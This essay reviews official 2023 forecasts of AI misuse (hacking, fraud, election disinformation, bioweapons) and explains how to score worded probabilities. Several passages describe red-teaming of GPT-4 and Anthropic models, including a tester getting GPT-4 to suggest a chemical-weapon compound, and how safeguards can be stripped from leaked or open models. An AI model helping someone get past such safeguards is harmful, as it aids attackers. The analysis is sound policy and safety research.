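# How the official AI misuse predictions of 2023 turned out

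## What governments and AI companies were worried about in 2023

In 2023 a handful of governments, police agencies and AI companies published predictions about how people would misuse artificial intelligence over the next one to three years. Misuse here means deliberate harm by someone using an AI system as a tool, such as a criminal, propagandist or terrorist, and excludes harm caused by the system malfunctioning. The predictions covered hacking, fraud, disinformation and weapons, especially biological and chemical ones. Many had dates, most of which have passed as of December 2026, so those predictions can now be checked.

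The technology behind nearly all of the predictions was the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text or computer code on request. *Frontier AI*, a UK Government discussion paper from October 2023, describes this training in two stages. The developer first runs the model through millions or billions of documents. At each word the model predicts the next one, at random to begin with and eventually much better than a person could. The developer then trains it on a smaller, curated set of examples so that it answers requests in the way the developer wants. The model gains abilities such as translating a letter or writing a working app from learning to predict words, not because anyone programs them in, so they are hard to foresee. Average performance improves fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, but in 2023 nobody could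 reliably predict which specific new abilities the next model would have.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first dated warnings

The US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It reached 100 million monthly users in two months, while TikTok took nine, according to the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 scored around the human median on calculus questions, while GPT-3.5, released only months earlier, had scored below most humans. Both models still "hallucinated", meaning they confidently made false statements.

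That same month, hundreds of people from industry, policy and universities signed an open letter calling for an immediate halt to work on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…*, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said "we are a little bit scared of this".

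Europol, the EU's police agency, issued an early warning in *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 27 March. On 21 July, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, which included testing their systems for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. Four days later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned a US Senate subcommittee of grave threats to national security within two to three years. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) included AI in its annual threat assessment in September. On 26 October, the British government published three papers on AI risk. In the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the UK the first country to summarise these risks formally.

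The papers were reading material for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and disinformation as a risk that AI might amplify.

These warnings had dates for different reasons, which affects how much weight a missed date should carry. DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023) covers only the year ahead because it is an annual document. The British report stopped at 2025 because officials found the subject too hard to assess further ahead, since progress was fast, experts had no agreed way to measure and compare models, and the technology had too many possible uses.

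In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used in training, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, while chip speed was doubling every one to two years and algorithmic efficiency about every year. Together, these rates imply growth of between 6-fold and 20-fold a year. If that is right, a law written for current models would be out of date before it took effect, so he asked senators to make policy for the technology of two or three years later, a date that, unlike the DHS date, is an empirical forecast.

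### The three fears

The clearest example of AI-assisted fraud was phishing, in which a criminal sends a message posing as a bank, a boss or some other trusted sender. People used to spot many of these messages by their bad spelling and grammar. Europol's experts pointed out that a fraudster with only basic English could use ChatGPT to write a convincing message and quickly adapt it to a fake investment offer or a fake order from a chief executive. Hacking belongs with fraud here because many intrusions begin with a phishing message. LLMs could also write simple malicious code for people who could not program.

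Staff at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were worried about disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive, in the 2024 election. They were also worried about how cheap it had become to make with AI. According to DHS, in June 2023 a social media account of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, created and shared a deepfake, an AI-made video imitating real people, that disparaged the US president and other Western leaders.

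The weapons example comes from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, was one of about 50 experts the company hired to probe the model. He told the Financial Times that he got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon (Murgia 2023, *OpenAI's red team*). OpenAI used findings like this to retrain the model before releasing it to the public.

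### Frontier models, safeguards and uplift

"Frontier model" is one of three terms that appear in almost everything officials wrote in 2023. It means a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best available at the time, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 and a few rivals. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, instead reserves the term for models that may have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Under that definition, an unchanged model could drop out of the category because society's defences had improved. The first definition works better for checking forecasts because it does not assume the danger that is in dispute.

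Safeguards are the training, filters and account bans meant to stop a model from helping with harm. OpenAI gave its testers an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards and later versions with more, and the launch version refused many requests that the early one had answered. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, acknowledged that these protections were limited and in some cases brittle. Europol's experts had found a range of criminal uses for GPT-3.5, and when they tried the same uses on GPT-4, all of them still worked.

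A company's safeguards also restrict only the people who use its model through the company. Once a developer publishes a model for download, or someone leaks it, as happened with a Meta model in early 2023, anyone with a copy can remove the safety features, and doing so was already fairly cheap in 2023. Safeguards matter for scoring the predictions because some of the gravest warnings applied only if developers failed to put them in place. If the harm never comes, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it.

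Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to a person who owns the textbook. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who tested GPT-4, told Gaulkin she was looking for anything that made the system a lot more dangerous than Google.

The weapons warnings of 2023 depended most on uplift, meaning how much AI helps someone beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Hardly anyone had measured it, so estimates were largely expert impressions. OpenAI's testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, but Gaulkin reported that there had been no rigorous comparison of speed. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023)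 uses the right baseline, help "relative to solely having internet access", and includes the company's guess that the effect was small but growing relatively fast. It also lists a comparison with search engines among the experiments Anthropic still wanted to run. The UK Government's discussion paper noted that studies of AI and dangerous science did not yet control for web search.

### Who made the predictions, and what they could see

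Intelligence agencies contributed to both the British report to 2025 and the American threat assessment. Secret sources are good for learning what hostile states, terrorist groups and criminal gangs are planning, but much less useful for learning what an unreleased model can do. The UK Government said in its report that it expected that governments would not have full insight into AI companies' progress, and that tracking who had adopted the technology would be difficult. Outsiders also cannot check the evidence behind an intelligence assessment. Europol kept a longer version of its report for police only, but its experts had no special access to the model. They held workshops and typed questions into the public ChatGPT.

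British ministers set up an AI Safety Institute, which they described to Parliament as a way to build the public sector's own capacity to test models.

The companies, by contrast, could study their own models before release but could not see misuse elsewhere, such as a fraud gang working with someone else's model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. For those seven months, the only outsiders who knew what it could do were people OpenAI had let in. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who worked on a version of its model without the monitoring that applied to ordinary customers. It published the broad conclusions but withheld the details as too sensitive. Amodei offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. The companies also had mixed interests. Amodei asked in the same testimony for mandatory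 testing of new models, and a frightening finding helps to make that case. John Burden, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had the opposite worry. He told Gaulkin that internal testing can push organisations to "shove things under the rug".

Most of the GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed were paid about $100 an hour, and the experts each worked 10 to 40 hours. The testers disagreed with one another, and at least one, Kahn, seems to have had mixed views. She told Murgia that she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" when she looked into cyberattacks on military systems, but she told Gaulkin, about GPT-4's usefulness for weapons, "I didn't think it was that scary."

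OpenAI also acknowledged that most members of its panel were highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its way of finding them had probably tilted the panel towards risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

Anthropic's contractor, the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, worked more systematically. Because an LLM gives different answers to the same question on different tries, the firm's scientists wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times. They then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the model that simulated its performance some months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. The improvement impressed the testers more than any single answer, and it probably led to forecasts that named a year. Casagrande (2023) wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande,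 PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that his team would probably have concluded that the risk was low if it had done the study twelve months earlier.

### Being able to help, being used, doing harm

Whether a model can help with a crime (capability), whether criminals use it (use) and whether victims suffer as a result (harm) are separate questions, though public debate tends to assume that each leads automatically to the next. Europol's workshops showed that ChatGPT could write a good phishing email, a capability that anyone can test at a keyboard. Establishing that fraudsters use it this way takes seized computers, account records or confessions. Establishing harm also requires showing that somebody lost money who would have kept it if the fraudster had written the email himself, and a victim can rarely tell who or what wrote the message.

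For weapons, the gap between what a model can do and an actual attack is wider. OpenAI stated that its testers had assessed what the model could do and had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use it to develop a weapon. It added that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to get. Burden doubted that doing the research was the biggest obstacle. Casagrande was dismayed by how much the models could provide, but also cautioned that testing a model does not show that its knowledge is enough to enable an attack, or that it would help an attacker more than a search engine or a library would.

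With disinformation, there is often evidence that AI was used but not that it changed what people believed. The DHS assessment documents that in April 2023 a news site under Chinese government control used a generative AI platform to push a false story about an American biological weapons laboratory in Kazakhstan. But the story was already circulating, and its appearance on one more website is not evidence that it persuaded any readers.

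People can run a downloaded model in private, and such use would probably go undetected, according to the British discussion paper. A shortage of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of low use than it looks.

To test the 2023 predictions, we need their exact wording, because some are about what AI could do and others are about what criminals would do, and one kind can be right when the other is wrong. We also need a rule for scoring words such as "likely". We can then check predictions about use against case reports, predictions about harm against crime statistics and counts of election fakes, and predictions about how much the models help against controlled experiments. Finally, we can compare the officials' accuracy with that of other forecasters for the same years.

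## The predictions in their original words

Officials and AI companies issued many warnings about misuse in 2023, most of them too vague to turn out right or wrong. Seventeen come close enough to a checkable claim to test. Twelve of these are from a short UK government document published in October 2023, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*. A basic mistake in that document, such as misjudging the speed of AI progress, would affect most of the list, so the seventeen tests are far from independent.

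The other five predictions come from four sources. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on defending computer networks, made two in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report came out slightly late for this list, on 24 January 2024, but it completes the British work of 2023 by adding the detail on hacking that the October report lacked. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyber and signals intelligence agency, made one prediction about elections in *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2023). The last two predictions are about biological weapons. Amodei made one to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and Casagrande made the other in a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forum that December.

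The table quotes the key words of each prediction. The probability column gives the forecaster's own word for likelihood, even if that was only "can". The horizon is the date by which the prediction should come true. Some predictions are conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated condition holds.

| No. | Source and date | Key words | Probability word | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
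| 1 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "almost certainly enable less-sophisticated threat actors to conduct previously unattainable attacks" | almost certainly | to 2025 (limit of the whole report) | none |
| 2 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "generative AI is unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" | unlikely | by 2025 | none |
| 3 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "criminals will be less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware" | less likely | to 2025 | none |
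| 4 | NCSC, Jan 2024 | "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" | almost certainly | two years (Jan 2026) | no significant breakthrough in transformative AI |
| 5 | NCSC, Jan 2024 | "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025" | unlikely | before 2025 | same as 4 |
| 6 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "highly likely accelerate the frequency and sophistication of scams, fraud, impersonation, ransomware" | highly likely | to 2025 (limit of the whole report) | none |
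| 7 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "increase in likelihood to 2025, becoming as significant as digital risks" | will | to 2025 | none |
| 8 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "can be used to increase the scale, persuasiveness and frequency of disinformation" | can | to 2025 (limit of the whole report) | none |
| 9 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "By 2026 synthetic media could comprise a large proportion of online content" | could; risks | by 2026 | none |
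| 10 | Communications Security Establishment, Dec 2023 | "foreign adversaries or hacktivists will use generative AI to influence voters" | very likely | next federal election, then set for 2025 | none |
| 11 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "dependence on physical supply chains will almost certainly remain an impediment" | almost certainly | to 2025 | none |
| 12 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "can be used to assemble knowledge on physical attacks by non-state violent actors" | can | to 2025 | none |
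| 13 | Amodei, July 2023 | "AI systems will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" | substantial risk | two to three years (July 2025 to July 2026) | no appropriate guardrails (written version only) |
| 14 | Casagrande, Dec 2023 | "models that could truly aid misuse might already be available" | might | next year (2024) | none here; "unless prevented" in a related forecast |
| 15 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" | more likely than | by 2025 | none |
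| 16 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "additional threats will almost certainly emerge that have not been anticipated" | almost certainly | to 2025 (limit of the whole report) | none |
| 17 | UK government, Oct 2023 | "most likely to manifest and to have the highest impact to 2025" | most likely | to 2025 | none |

Only eight of the seventeen predictions (1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 16) use a term from an official probability scale, and four of them use "almost certainly". Three others are comparisons, such as "less likely", with no stated probability. Amodei's "substantial risk" doesn't correspond to an agreed probability either. Some people would call a 10% chance of a mass-casualty weapon substantial, and others would reserve the word for a chance closer to 50%.

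The dates are also ambiguous. Strictly, "by 2025" means before 1 January 2025, fourteen months after the British report came out, while "to 2025" could include all of that year. In one paragraph, officials wrote "over the next 18 months", which runs to April 2025. The choice of deadline can change whether a prediction counts as correct. An extra year makes prediction 1 more likely to come true, since weaker attackers have longer to fulfil it, and prediction 2 more likely to fail, since there is more time for automated hacking to develop.

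### Hacking and crime

The UK government worded Prediction 1 in two ways, one stronger than the other. In the summary of its report, it wrote that generative AI, meaning AI that creates new content such as text or images, would enable weaker attackers to carry out attacks that had been beyond them. In the body, it wrote only that AI would "continue to lower the barriers to entry" for people attempting such attacks. This weaker claim could be true even if nobody carried out an attack that had been beyond them, and "continue" implies that the barriers were already falling in October 2023. The table uses the stronger version from the summary, which can be confirmed only by attacks from people who could not have managed them before.

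Prediction 2, about automated hacking, depends on the word "fully". Officials thought AI could already make intrusions faster and larger, through tailored phishing and copied malware (malicious software). They thought experiments in using AI to find software flaws and evade detection were much less mature. So they expected AI to do parts of an attack and people to do the rest. The prediction would still be correct if AI ran nine-tenths of an attack.

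In prediction 3, officials call new malware "less likely" without saying what they are comparing it to. The previous sentence in the report lists scams, fraud and several other crimes as highly likely to accelerate, so presumably they meant less likely than those. Almost any probability would fit this wording, but the ranking does show that officials expected criminals to find AI more useful for deceiving people than for writing original malware.

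The NCSC was more precise about who would benefit. It graded the uplift AI would give three groups of attackers over two years, on a rising scale of minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant.

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | moderate | moderate | uplift |
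| Phishing, other deception and passwords | uplift | uplift | significant, from a low base |
| Malware and tools that exploit software flaws | realistic possibility of uplift | minimal | moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | minimal | minimal | none |
| Stealing data | uplift | uplift | uplift |

The NCSC's text does not quite match this grid. In the text, the agency judged it highly likely that only attackers who were already capable would get any limited uplift in writing malware, finding software flaws and moving through networks. In the grid, novices gain more from AI in malware than organised criminals do. The phrase "from a low base" may explain the difference, since someone with no skill can improve a lot and still write poor malware. But the document can be read either way on whether the NCSC expected AI-written malware from beginners.

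Prediction 4, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, is a claim about cause as well as quantity. Unusually, the NCSC also named a sign to look for, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers had put AI to effective use. That inference is weak, because recorded attacks can also rise when a war starts, when more gangs enter the ransomware business (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) or when victims report more. A flat count would not refute the prediction either, because the NCSC expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the threat. Attackers could therefore get real help from AI in a year when successful attacks fell.

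The agency never defined "more advanced uses" in prediction 5. Its examples suggest it meant AI that generates advanced malware, perhaps malware that gets past current security filters. It thought this would require good training data, and saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware on file to train such a model. "Before 2025" covered only the next eleven months, which left little time for the prediction to prove wrong.

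Both NCSC predictions assume "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". The glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. The assumption hardly matters for prediction 4, because a breakthrough would presumably mean more attacks, but it matters a lot for prediction 5. If attackers had found advanced uses early, the NCSC could have said that a breakthrough had occurred and its forecast no longer applied. To its credit, the agency told readers to keep the assumption under review.

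Prediction 6 names eight things that criminals' use of AI would accelerate. Besides the four in the table, they are currency theft, data harvesting, child sexual abuse images and voice cloning. Officials did not say whether all eight had to increase for the prediction to be correct. The October report called faster growth in ransomware "highly likely", while in January the NCSC thought it only "likely" that AI would contribute to the ransomware threat. Officials expected most criminals to take up AI at about the same pace as everyone else, with a few innovators adopting it sooner.

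### Disinformation

Predictions 7 and 17 are hard to reconcile. In prediction 17, digital risks, such as hacking and fraud, rank highest for both likelihood and impact to 2025, but in prediction 7, risks to political systems become "as significant as digital risks" over the same period. The best reading is probably that prediction 17 covers the whole period from late 2023, with digital risks leading for most of it, and prediction 7 describes 2025, when political risks would have caught up. Officials gave no measure for comparing a stolen bank balance with a misled electorate, so even a well-informed judge would have to choose one.

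Prediction 8 is more a statement about the technology than a forecast. The UK government wrote that generative AI tools had already proved capable of persuading people on political issues, and that propagandists could use them to make disinformation more plentiful, more frequent and more persuasive. An experiment can test whether AI persuades people but cannot show that propagandists used the tools, and prediction 8 could be true even if they did not.

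Officials wrote that synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text made by AI, "could" make up a large share of online content by 2026, a year past the limit they had set for their report. They did not say what share counts as large, or whether to measure it by web pages, posts or viewing time. These measures give very different results, since a website can publish thousands of machine-written articles that nobody reads. Officials also wrote that synthetic media "risks eroding public trust in government" and increasing polarisation and extremism. Surveys can track trust, but governments lose it for many reasons, and because officials wrote only "risks", the claim remains true even if trust holds up.

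Canada's prediction is much easier to assess. The Communications Security Establishment judged it "very likely", or 75 to 89% on its published scale, that foreign adversaries or hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) would use generative AI to influence voters before the next federal election. It repeated this judgement in its news release of 6 December and said that influencing voters was already seven times as common as targeting election infrastructure (Communications Security Establishment, 2023).

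A later passage of the Canadian report is more cautious, saying that foreign adversaries would "likely" use generative AI to target the election in the next two years. On the same scale, "likely" means 60 to 74%. The two statements are compatible because "foreign adversaries or hacktivists" is a larger group than foreign adversaries alone. Quoting only the higher figure as Canada's estimate of foreign interference therefore overstates that estimate.

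The agency found that online disinformation had targeted voters in all 146 national elections held worldwide between its July 2021 report and spring 2023. Disinformation at the next Canadian election was therefore almost certain, but it was unclear whether the named groups would use AI for it. Fairly few cases of AI fakes spreading election disinformation had been reported by then, and the agency considered Canada a lower-priority target than the United States or Britain.

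The prediction covers attempts, so even a clumsy fake that changed no votes would count, but only if a foreign adversary or a hacktivist was behind it. That may be impossible to establish, because the agency found that 85% of cyber activity against elections in 2022 had no known state sponsor, and that the source of AI-made disinformation was usually unclear.

### Weapons

The UK government gave both a warning and a reassurance about terrorism in the same paragraph. It warned that generative AI had the potential to help terrorists with propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning. Further on, officials added that the technology "can be used" to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. Prediction 12 combines these statements and, like prediction 8, is mostly about what the technology makes possible.

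Prediction 11, the reassurance, is that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an impediment to sophisticated attacks. "Impediment" is a modest word, since even a month's delay would count as one. The same officials wrote that the barriers to making such weapons had been falling and that AI could speed this up. The barriers they listed were components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. So prediction 11 would still be correct if the danger increased greatly, as long as attackers still had trouble getting materials.

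Amodei's forecast was about knowledge. The "missing pieces" are steps in making a biological weapon that require expertise people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He reported that AI in 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He and the British officials could therefore both be right if AI supplied all the knowledge but materials stayed hard to get.

Amodei gave senators two versions of his forecast on the same day. In his written testimony, he saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of this knowledge "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left that clause out of the shorter statement he read aloud, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Hendrix's unofficial *Transcript* (2023) lacks it too, so the omission is unlikely to be a stenographer's error.

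He also changed the consequence when he spoke. He had written that better AI "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for such an attack. In speech, he described the consequence as "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". This drops "could" and "technical capability", so a listener might well take it as a forecast that more people would be in a position to attack, rather than that more people could know how.

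Amodei may have left the condition out of his opening statement for innocent reasons, since such statements are short and the senators had the full text. Almost immediately afterwards, he said that Anthropic had added safeguards to its own models and that private action was not enough, so an attentive listener could have worked out the condition. But people dropped the forecast's qualifications as they repeated it, starting at the hearing itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the testimony, said in his opening remarks that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that "it may be shorter". The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* described Amodei as predicting that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. By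 then the prediction was about what attackers could do with AI systems rather than what the systems would be able to do.

The missing clause greatly changes how we check prediction 13. Without it, we would only have to test whether the best models of mid-2026 could supply all the knowledge. Its condition means we also have to decide whether the guardrails were "appropriate", and then find out what the models could do without them. The table follows the written version because it states Amodei's view more fully. His condition could excuse a forecast that turned out too alarming, whereas the NCSC's assumption could excuse one that turned out too calm.

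Anthropic published the third and most cautious version the next day, in its post on red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company worried that such risks, "if unmitigated", might be "actualized in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". It did not say whether "actualized" meant that a model could help with an attack or that someone had carried one out.

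Anthropic also reported in the post that expert-level answers were infrequent in most of the areas it studied but more frequent in others. Answers improved as models got larger, and the company expected access to tools to improve them further. An attacker would often need to string together many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer was not enough for harm, and Anthropic thought safeguards could work. It found that straightforward changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect all the pieces. It had already put both into its public model.

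So Anthropic had partly met the condition within a day of the forecast. It is less clear what the condition required of everyone else. Amodei warned senators that bad actors could build their own AI, steal a company's model or adapt an openly available one, and Anthropic's post also raised the problem with open models. Amodei did not say whether the condition would be met if the leading companies had good guardrails but a capable open model had none.

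In prediction 14, Casagrande looked back on his team's tests of Anthropic's models and wrote that if they had done the study a year later, models that could truly aid misuse "might already be available". Because he wrote "might", the prediction can hardly be wrong. He made a firmer forecast later in the same statement, when discussing a small experiment that his company ran with the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Teams planned a biological attack on paper, and those with an LLM did no better on the science than those with only the internet. Casagrande thought the models' frequent errors might be one reason, and wrote that "unless prevented, next year's models will not have this shortcoming".

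That claim is bolder because it uses the word "will" and sets a deadline of the end of 2024. It is also narrower because it covers only how often models make mistakes when someone plans a scientific project with many steps. A model could meet that standard and still give little help to a person without laboratory skills. By "unless prevented", he presumably meant that developers could stop models from answering dangerous questions, which he urged them to do, since no company wants its product to keep making mistakes. His other explanation for the result was that the researchers had not yet learned to use LLMs well, and he expected users to improve too.

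### New threats and surprises

According to prediction 15, by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Whether a risk counts as new largely depends on how we classify crimes. A phone call in a cloned voice is a new crime if we classify by technique, but a very old one if we classify by what the caller wants. The rest of the sentence is firmer, predicting that AI "will increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats", although one good example would be enough to make that true of "some threats".

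Prediction 16, that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, is the safest on the list because any harm missing from a short government report would confirm it. It is more useful as an admission that officials had little confidence in their own list.

Officials explained that distrust in a companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, which draws on consultations with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Outsiders could not see models during development, and companies disclosed little about their training data. The paper also calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. For the longer term, officials wrote five scenarios for 2030 instead of predictions. That was a defensible choice for planning, but we cannot score scenarios against what happened, and 2030 has not arrived.

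### Warnings too loose to score

The best-known warnings of 2023 are mostly missing from the table. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the same Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it could go terribly wrong", as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recalled at the July hearing. Altman named no date or kind of harm in that line, and it is hard to imagine what would refute it. That autumn Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. She specified a type of weapon but gave no date or probability.

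OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is more careful but no easier to score, because the company described what the model could do and did not say how likely anyone was to use it to make a weapon.

Europol came closer to a testable prediction in March. Its experts expected AI-written phishing and disinformation to become more authentic and harder to tell from human work. They also warned that "dark LLMs", chatbots without safeguards that criminals might host on hidden parts of the internet, "may become a key criminal business model of the future". Investigators can look for such services, but "may" allows for any outcome, "the future" sets no deadline, and it is unclear how much revenue makes a business model "key". The "grim outlook" that made the headlines was vaguer still. In the report, the phrase referred to criminals' use of ChatGPT to write malicious code, given how much such tools would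 improve. In the statement quoted in Reuters' *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023), it referred to criminal exploitation of LLMs in general.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2023) covers a clear period of one year and uses many probability words, but it describes events too vaguely to count. For example, it says that AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics". On hacking, DHS wrote in the present tense that attackers were using AI to compromise more victims. On weapons, it said that the combination of AI and scientific research "raises the potential" for new chemical compounds that could endanger public health, but it expected any deliberate use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats against the United States to be limited.

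The table leaves out one DHS prediction that nearly qualified. The department thought Russia, China and Iran were likely to use AI to improve the quality and breadth of their influence operations (organised and usually covert attempts to shift public opinion) against American audiences. The prediction names the actors, the target and the tool. But DHS had already documented Russian and Chinese use of AI for propaganda in the spring and summer of 2023, so further use was easy to predict, and the department gave no way to measure whether the quality had improved.

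## How to score a prediction made in words

Eight of the seventeen predictions use a term from an official probability scale, so we can convert each term to a number and score that number against what happened. The other nine need separate rules.

Official scales exist because people read the same phrase very differently. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean good odds and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

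### The probability yardstick

The British scale, called the probability yardstick, gives each of seven terms a range of probabilities. The Ministry of Defence's intelligence staff developed the first common version in the early 2000s, and analysts across the British government now use an updated one. Officials printed it in their October 2023 report on AI, and the NCSC uses it for all its judgements. The last column below lists the midpoint of each range.

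| Term | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% | 45% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% | 65% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% | 97.5% |

The terms' probability ranges have six gaps between them, each about five percentage points wide, so an official who thinks something is 92% likely must round up to "almost certain" or down to "highly likely". Defence Intelligence (2023) explained that it left the gaps on purpose, to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The current version of the scale also has no term for a 50% chance, although "realistic possibility" went up to 50% in the version officials printed in 2023.

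According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Under the same guidance, they also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound the evidence is and how quickly the situation might change. The October 2023 report gives probabilities but no confidence ratings, so readers can't tell whether an "unlikely" came from months of testing or was closer to a hunch.

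Scoring a range requires a single number, and the midpoint is the obvious choice. If the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the midpoint is its average. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by this kind of rounding. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics to the midpoints of seven ranges, using two scales from American intelligence, and scored them again. The average score got worse by only 0.7% on one scale and 1.9% on the other. The best forecasters' scores got worse by 6% and 40%, because the rounding erased fine distinctions they had made. Midpoints are therefore reasonably fair to an ordinary forecaster but may understate the accuracy of a very good one.

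Using midpoints, "almost certainly" becomes 97.5% (predictions 1, 4, 11 and 16), "highly likely" becomes 85% (prediction 6), and "unlikely" becomes 30% (predictions 2 and 5). Canada's "very likely" (prediction 10) comes from a different scale, where its midpoint is 82%.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. If an agency calls a hundred things unlikely, about thirty of them should happen. If none do, the agency was too cautious, even though each prediction looks right.

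Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a meteorologist in a region where it rains every tenth day, who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The meteorologist lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

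The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters were hedging to suit the scoring system instead of stating what they believed. In its usual modern form, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

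N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability as a fraction, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's version ran from 0 to 2 because he counted the errors for rain and for no rain separately, so we halve his figures to compare them with modern ones.

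Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome rewards honesty. Suppose an official thinks an event is 80% likely. If she says 80%, her expected score is 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 97.5%, her expected score worsens to 0.19, because the heavy penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the small gain if it does.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the score into three parts:

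Brier score = variability − discrimination + calibration error

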